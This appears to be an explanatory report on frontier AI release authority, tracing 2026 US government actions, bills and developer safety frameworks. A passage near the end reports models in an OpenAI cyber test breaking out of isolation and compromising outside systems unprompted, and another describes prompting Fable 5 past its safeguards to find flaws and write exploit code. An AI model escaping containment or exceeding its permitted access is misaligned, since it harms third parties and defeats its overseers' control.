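# Delegating frontier AI release decisions to developers: whether governments can, and what oversight it would need

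## Release authority and who holds it now

Release authority is the power to decide whether an AI model may be released outside the team that built it, and on what terms. Debate about it mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities can help someone break into a network or work towards a biological weapon. Someone therefore has to judge before a release whether the dangers are acceptable. The developer knows the model best but earns money from releasing it. Governments have no product to sell, but they tend to have fewer specialists and less access to the model. Some people want governments to make this judgment, some would leave it to the developer, and others would give it to an industry body or to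 private verifiers licensed by a government. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but federal officials forced one pair of models off the market that year and shaped the release of another.

Legislators and agencies define a "frontier" model by the computing power used to train it, the size of its developer, or what it can do in tests. A developer can work out in advance whether its model will exceed a computing threshold. A capability threshold requires testing the model first, so whoever runs the test helps decide which models count as frontier.

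Developers usually release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers, and then to the public through an app or a paid connection to their servers. Some also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets anyone copy, run and alter it. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. A developer can also release one model in several forms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released a single underlying model as two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organisations for use in cyber defence. A release decision therefore covers whether to release a model, who gets it, and with which safeguards.

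### The four parts of release authority

Release authority has four parts, and different bodies can hold them. For example, an imaginary company called Tern Labs wants to start selling its model Tern 4 to the public on 1 March.

Somebody first has to set the standard, which in this case is that Tern 4, with its safeguards on, must not give an unskilled user real help in breaking into a company network. Somebody then has to test the model. The testers make 200 attempts to get round the safeguards, and four succeed, each producing a piece of a workable attack. Next, somebody has to decide whether to release the model. Four failures in 200 do not settle whether Tern 4 gives "real help", so the decision requires judgment as well as measurement, and two honest reviewers could disagree. Finally, somebody needs the power to reverse an approval. In April a user posts a trick that defeats the safeguards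 every time, and it then matters a great deal who can take Tern 4 off the market and how fast.

### Delegation and what resembles it

Delegation means that a government lets another body exercise one of its powers, on terms, and can take that power back. For Tern 4, a statute might give an agency the power to approve releases. The agency would write the standard and authorise a review unit inside Tern Labs to test the model and make the decision in the agency's name. The agency would re-test a sample of the unit's work and keep for itself the power to halt sales (a reserved power).

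People often mistake three other arrangements for delegation: the government has never claimed the power to decide on releases, it holds that power and takes advice from the developer, or it holds the power in law but approves whatever the developer concludes. The table shows who would hold each part for Tern 4.

| Arrangement | Standard | Testing | Decision | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Agency | Tern Labs' authorised unit, with sample re-tests by the agency | Tern Labs' authorised unit, in the agency's name | Agency |
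| Power never claimed | Tern Labs | Tern Labs | Tern Labs | Tern Labs |
| Government takes advice | Agency | Tern Labs, and the agency where it wishes | Agency, after hearing Tern Labs | Agency |
| Signature without review | Agency on paper | Tern Labs | Agency on paper, Tern Labs in fact | Agency on paper |

An outsider could not tell these arrangements apart on 1 March, because in each the tests look tolerable and Tern 4 goes on sale. The differences appear in April, or if the tests were flawed.

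Where the government never claimed the power, officials who read about the trick in April can telephone Tern Labs and ask it to act. If the company refuses, they can do nothing more unless an unrelated law happens to give them a way. Without a new statute, the government cannot attach terms to a power it does not have, or take that power back. People sometimes describe this as a government "trusting" the companies or "leaving it to them", which makes it sound as if the government had granted them authority.

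A government is in a much stronger position if it asks for a developer's advice on release than if it delegates the decision. When Tern Labs recommends release, an official who has read the same 200 results can still refuse.

Approval that is only a formality is harder to spot than open delegation, because the law behind it may be word for word the same as the law behind a real review. The difference is whether the agency has the staff and the will to disagree with the developer. Suppose Tern Labs had reported four failures when there were forty. If nobody at the agency would have noticed, the company made the decision and the agency merely took responsibility for it. This is in one way worse than open delegation, because a government that believes it is making the decision itself sees no need for checks on the company that actually makes it.

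Officials can also have more power in practice than on paper, when they lack formal authority to approve a release but get what they want by asking. Much of what happened in the United States in 2026 fits this description.

### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before public release since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give it early access, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The tests look for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did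 not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it expected to impose based on the results, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

Based on public information, CAISI only did some of the testing. The companies wrote their own standards, made the release decisions and could withdraw their own models. However, Claims Journal reported that the White House had opposed a plan by Anthropic to widen access to Mythos, a model whose ability to find weak points in cyber defences had worried officials in Washington that spring.

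President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3, which concerns releases, gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days for two tasks. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical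 infrastructure, that receive the model early.

Under the executive order, a participating developer would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) instead describes the access as up to 30 days before public release, which is a later stage. An earlier draft of the order reportedly contemplated 90 days. King & Spalding, citing Politico, says the administration withdrew that draft in May after David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", urged Trump to reconsider.

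Section 3(c), the most important provision for release authority, states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause stops anyone from reading a licensing power into section 3, but it does not remove any power an agency holds under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves such powers.

The order therefore gave the NSA director control of the threshold that determines which models qualify for review, but it set no standard for how much danger is too much. Developers could offer their models for testing or decline, and they kept the decision to release them. Section 3 did not provide a way to reverse a release. The threshold also rests on cyber capability alone, so a model with alarming biological knowledge and ordinary hacking skill would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service's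 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, listed further gaps that a voluntary scheme could leave: major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

### The Fable 5 directive

Ten days after the order, the government reversed Anthropic's 9 June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June suspending access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

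Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods or technology go abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national inside the country receives the technology. The controls are normally meant to limit who may have an item, but here they applied to a commercial service that had hundreds of millions of users and no nationality check, so they had the effect of a recall.

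The government's letter gave no specifics about the danger. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several weaker ones, including a competitor's, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account warrants some caution. The government's side is even harder to assess. Officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls, and when the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them.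 Outsiders cannot tell from this record whether the danger justified the recall.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

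Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He also attached conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep those commitments or if circumstances changed.

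Anthropic set the standard for its own launch and made the decision, after sharing the testing with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups. The Commerce Department then took the power to reverse that decision and, for 18 days, to decide whether Fable 5 could return. Neither step followed a published standard. Anthropic objected to the procedure, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet those criteria.

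### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration had become more heavy-handed in general.

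Accounts differ slightly on what the government's approval involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI put it more mildly in public. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described a limited preview, at the government's request, for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said the company did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

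CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not detail them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official rejected that phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to the official, the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

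That reply is correct about the June order but leaves out much of what happened. Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, and his department had just shown, with Fable 5, what it could do to a model of that calibre. OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than advice. Fear of the same treatment is too simple an explanation for the company's cooperation, however, since Axios also learned that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI kept the legal authority to decide, but in practice it shared the decision with officials, who controlled the stage between staff use and public sale, and it shared the testing with CAISI. The standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet is unknown. The power to reverse the release lay with OpenAI, which could withdraw the model, and in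 the background with the Commerce Department.

This pattern continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration now dictated which organisations got early access to new models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the White House still described participation as voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed.

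### The unpublished framework

The framework that Trump had ordered in June offered a way out of this case-by-case bargaining. On 4 August, officials went through it in Washington with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Forlini's sources still described it as a draft, but *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) later reported that it was completed on 1 August.

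The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The public does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies the framework exempts open-weight models, though they were considering extending it to cover them. If that exemption stands, the review will not cover open-weight releases, the only kind that nobody can undo.

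Keeping the benchmark classified is easy to defend, because a public list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help hackers and let developers train their models to the test. That defence does not cover the rest of the framework, such as who takes part, how long a review lasts and what follows from a bad result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to release the framework on behalf of more than 25 organisations from the left and the right. Their argument was partly about competition, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies knew the rules while their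 rivals had to guess.

The administration had still not released the framework as of 13 October, the date of the latest clear account of its status. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. That label fits the events of the summer better than the text of the order. A licensing system would normally give applicants a standard they can read and some way to contest a refusal. Here only selected companies have seen the standard, and section 5 of the order rules out any new right that a developer could enforce in court. Of the four parts, officials control the threshold for which models to review, and they share the testing with developers that agree to it. The release decision formally remains with the developer. Nothing known about the framework gives the government any power to reverse that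 decision beyond the one it used in June.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Trump posted the text on his social media site. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to implement "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were working. Each company also promised that a committee of its board would evaluate the auditors' reports. The text left open the possibility of putting these steps into law later.

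Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and he called the accord "morally binding". The government delegated no power to approve releases, because it claims none, so it has nothing to take back. It also attached no terms that it could enforce in court. The accord is closest to the case in which a government never claimed the power, except that the companies also promised to let an outsider look. Some of the steps they agreed to were ones they had already taken or promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

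A developer that polices itself can decide not to proceed with a release. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, even though this went against its commercial interest, at least in the short run. This example does not show how often a developer would make the same choice when a competitor was about to launch.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls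 in place. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that day to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, 2026).

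Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the companies must have the internal standards that an auditor would apply. Under the accord, each company therefore sets the standard for its controls and decides on its own releases. It shares the testing with an auditor it hires, and the audit reports go to its own board. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not among the six signatories. The December commitments also don't cover reversing a release, a power that still rests with each company and, through export controls, with the Commerce Department.

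## The case for government deciding each release

Supporters of government control argue that a release decision is partly about how much danger other people should have to live with, and that a developer's knowledge of its model does not entitle it to decide that. If criminals used Tern 4 to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients might never have heard of Tern Labs, let alone bought its model or agreed to the risk. They have no say in who runs the company, but they do have a say in who runs the government, and an agency that approved Tern 4 would have to defend its decision before legislators and courts.

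Supporters also doubt that a company's decision to withhold a model would last. Tern Labs could hold Tern 4 back in February and release it in March because a rival had launched something similar. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls self-regulation unstable because developers can revise their safety commitments at will. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, similarly objects that developers can abandon voluntary testing at any time.

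Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said when announcing the SAFE AI Act, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In September, ARI (2026) and other groups signed a harsher letter to Senate leaders. They accused the leading companies of releasing products that endanger users and of hiding part of what they knew about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They concluded that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

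These complaints are reasons not to leave developers alone, but they support an independent auditor almost as well as a government agency. The letter asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, which is less than a government decision on every release. Even a developer can agree with much of the letter. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", yet OpenAI wants developers to keep the release decision. The case for government deciding each release therefore also depends on the claim that applying the rules to a particular model involves a public choice, as it does in the dispute over whether Tern 4 gives "real help".

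### Licences and vetoes

Proposals for official approval of AI models predate the events of 2026. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) drew on the US regulation of medicines and aircraft to propose that developers need permission before a very large training run and again before deployment. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers could not sell a system across state or national borders until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

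Sexton cites cars, medicines and nuclear energy as precedents for vetting a product before it reaches the public. Cars are a poor example because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. Medicines fit better because a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

Approval of this kind is a licence, which keeps a model off the market until officials approve it. A veto lets a model go on sale unless officials block it. If the agency's testers are only halfway through their work on 1 March, Tern 4 waits under a licence but launches under a veto. An overworked agency therefore delays releases under a licence and lets dangerous models through under a veto. Most of the American proposals of 2026 that people describe as government control are vetoes, and one is neither a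 licence nor a veto.

### Five designs

Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The commerce secretary could veto a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, whereas the rival MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three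 bills then before Congress.

Hashim and colleagues stress that the draft's timing is a weakness. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without most of the system meant to inform that decision, which is uncomfortably close to what happened to Fable 5.

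ARI would have the government write minimum standards for the safety framework that each large developer must publish. Examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). The government could eventually share the compliance work with accredited private verifiers, but it alone would judge adequacy, impose penalties and issue halt orders. Developers would still make routine release decisions, within frameworks that must state in advance when they will stop. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they resolved the dispute.

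In Sexton's simpler version, CAISI would review every new frontier model and answer one question, "Is this model safe to release?" A model that failed would stay off the market, but only for a limited time. Sexton also considers licensed private verifiers workable and does not choose between the two approaches.

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, gives government a narrower job. Developers would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that government needed legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.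 The company left the form of that authority open. In its main option, an agency could act if a developer had skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

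OpenAI's blueprint, from the same month, would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models reach the public, once CAISI had the staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

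| Design | Who tests | Who decides | Standard | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer, unless the commerce secretary blocks | Set by government | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| ARI blueprint | Government, perhaps joined later by accredited verifiers | Developer, within its framework, unless government halts it | Federal minimum for each developer's framework | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
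| Third Way's CAISI option | CAISI | CAISI | Whether the model is safe to release | No review period given |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer, with review by an independent evaluator | Developer, unless an agency or court acts on a violation | Significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | Independent evaluation starts within six months of the law |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI | Developer | None that can stop a release | Deadline in law, after which the developer may release |

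Only the CAISI option requires a public body to approve each model. OpenAI's blueprint requires government testing before every major release but leaves the decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, with such a deadline, the requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep up. A developer that expected an unfavorable finding would therefore benefit if CAISI were understaffed.

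### Delay

Critics of an approval system usually object that it would be slow, and compare it with the approval of medicines. Sexton, who favours vetting, concedes that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months, while agencies like the FDA can take years, or decades if the rules are too strict. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. A two-year review would be useless for a model that its developer expects to replace within six months.

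But that ingredient is an extreme case. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on a priority drug within six. Most of the years before that go into clinical trials, because a company has to wait to see what happens to patients. Evaluators can run thousands of tests on an AI model at once. Some questions take longer, such as whether a model helps an untrained person in a real laboratory, but most of the waiting that slows drug development doesn't apply to AI models.

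The summer of 2026 gives a better idea of how quickly a government could review a release. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public two weeks after news broke of the government's request. A review lasting weeks therefore seems feasible, at least for one or two models that have the attention of senior officials. Neither case shows how long developers would wait if they all needed an answer in the same month, and a fast review may not be a careful one.

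Delay also does less harm if a release happens in stages. Sexton wants the defenders of critical infrastructure to get a model first, so they can start fixing weaknesses while the review for public release continues. For Tern 4, the agency might clear sales to hospitals and power companies on 1 March and spend another three weeks reviewing the public version.

### Political use of the power

An agency with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it against a company the president dislikes. Sexton acknowledges this problem with his own proposal, warning that the current administration or a later one could use control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. He asks whether officials singled out Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order.

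The evidence for favouritism is thin. Sexton bases the claim that the two models were similar on a comparison of how well they write code, which does not establish that they were equally dangerous. The administration also restricted OpenAI's next model within weeks. But the government did treat two companies differently without a published rule, so nobody can check whether it had a good reason. Sexton regards this as harmful in itself, because the public learns nothing about a model's safety from an approval that may depend on the developer's relations with the White House.

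He answers that refusing to pass a law would not remove the power. A standing government veto, he writes, is "already the status quo". ARI likewise describes an administration that regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, Congress is choosing whether to limit an existing veto. The argument is persuasive as long as a new law would replace the improvised powers. A statute that created a review but left export controls available for the same purpose would give a hostile administration a second way to block releases.

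The proposals limit the power in different ways. ARI would let only senior officials in offices named by statute issue an emergency order, which would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's June framework offers several safeguards that legislators could combine. They could require the agency to sue for any remedy, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The last restriction would protect a developer from officials with a grudge, but it would also prevent honest officials from acting if they thought both the developer and its evaluator had missed something.

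By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that went further. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deference to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill required the court to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale.

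Hashim saw the bill as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the bill's language on overriding state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some other problems. The Fable 5 directive would probably have failed the bill's test, if Anthropic's account of the evidence is correct. An order against Tern 4 in April might also fail it, when officials know a trick defeats the model's safeguards but cannot yet show that a disaster is imminent. ARI's 72-hour order handles that situation better, because the government can act first and has to prove its case within days.

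### Published criteria and large incumbents

A law could end most of the secrecy of the 2026 reviews. ARI proposes that the regulator publish every developer's framework and the minimum standards behind it, so that a small company could read the same rules as Google. Some of the cyber tests would still have to be classified, and Sexton wants reviewers to consult the intelligence agencies. A developer that failed a classified test could appeal effectively only if the judge had clearance to examine the test.

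Compulsory review could also favour the largest companies, which can most easily pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a month's delay. The proposals address this by exempting smaller developers. ARI would cover only developers that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic would set the computing threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and also require either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending.

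These thresholds protect small developers but leave a gap. A company with $50 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would fall outside Anthropic's rules, however dangerous its model. Both organisations expect the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggest moving towards a threshold based on capability. That would close the gap, but it would also subject small companies to the review and the costs that the exemption was meant to spare them.

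### The competence government would need

Democratic accountability gives a government the right to decide each release, but doesn't ensure that it decides well. To justify that role, a government would have to show that its reviewers can catch a developer's mistakes with their own tests. It would also have to finish reviews in time, treat companies with similar models alike, and be willing to refuse a popular product. Speed is the main difficulty with a licence, because every release has to wait for a decision. A veto requires better detection, because a dangerous model is released by default if nobody notices the danger.

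ARI believes that the government can maintain the necessary expertise and that its likely limit is "volume, not competence". Its blueprint offers no test results to support this, but the small number of developers makes it more plausible. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

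Money is the more immediate obstacle. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic assessment, and he asks Congress for at least $100 million a year. ARI adds that even if private verifiers one day do most of the examining, federal staff should keep doing some of it in every area of risk, so that the government can still repeat a verifier's work and judge its quality.

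## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

The people who trained a model know much of what a government reviewer would need to know. Tern Labs' developers know what went into Tern 4's training, which of its abilities surprised them and which safeguards they added in the final week. They can also test the model without its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the public relies on large developers to learn what the most advanced systems can do. They conceded that this "may be disturbing" but expected it to remain necessary even under strong regulation.

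Tern Labs can also act fastest on what it learns. When the trick appears in April, its staff can block it, limit Tern 4 to known customers or switch the model off that afternoon. An agency would first have to confirm the problem and then order the company to act. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system covers research jobs, not products on sale, but it gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can stop a model it runs itself.

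A developer that decides alone cannot blame anyone else for the result. If criminals use Tern 4 against a hospital, the company faces lawsuits and loses customers, and it cannot tell a jury that officials approved the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's claims under state law. A licence for AI models might protect developers in a similar way, and so remove one of their reasons for caution.

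But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a release caused $500 billion of damage, most of the loss would fall on other people. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters ordinary harms better than it deters the catastrophes that make people ask who should control releases.

Developers sometimes choose to pause training or releases. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 30 November, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

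The August pause also counts against the argument from knowledge, because it followed an incident that OpenAI failed to prevent even though it knew the models involved better than any outsider did. During an internal cyber test, models running with reduced safeguards broke through the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

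### How developers decide

OpenAI's November account divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. The criteria for release come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, but it was still applying this framework in September.

OpenAI chooses which dangers to track and sets two thresholds for each. Its 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

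Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses a request, so that its safeguards do not hide its abilities. Each test has a set score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold based on all the evidence, not test scores alone.

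If the model has reached High, staff also report on its safeguards. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and estimate how well these work and how much risk remains. Tern 4's four failures in 200 attempts would go into a report like this. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the release decision. He appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse his decision.

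In September 2026, OpenAI applied these thresholds and announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards for that level. The company wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and chose the safeguards that would allow its release. It did not need anyone outside the company to agree, though an outsider might well have reached the same conclusions.

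OpenAI also wants to prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had made safety cases part of its procedure.

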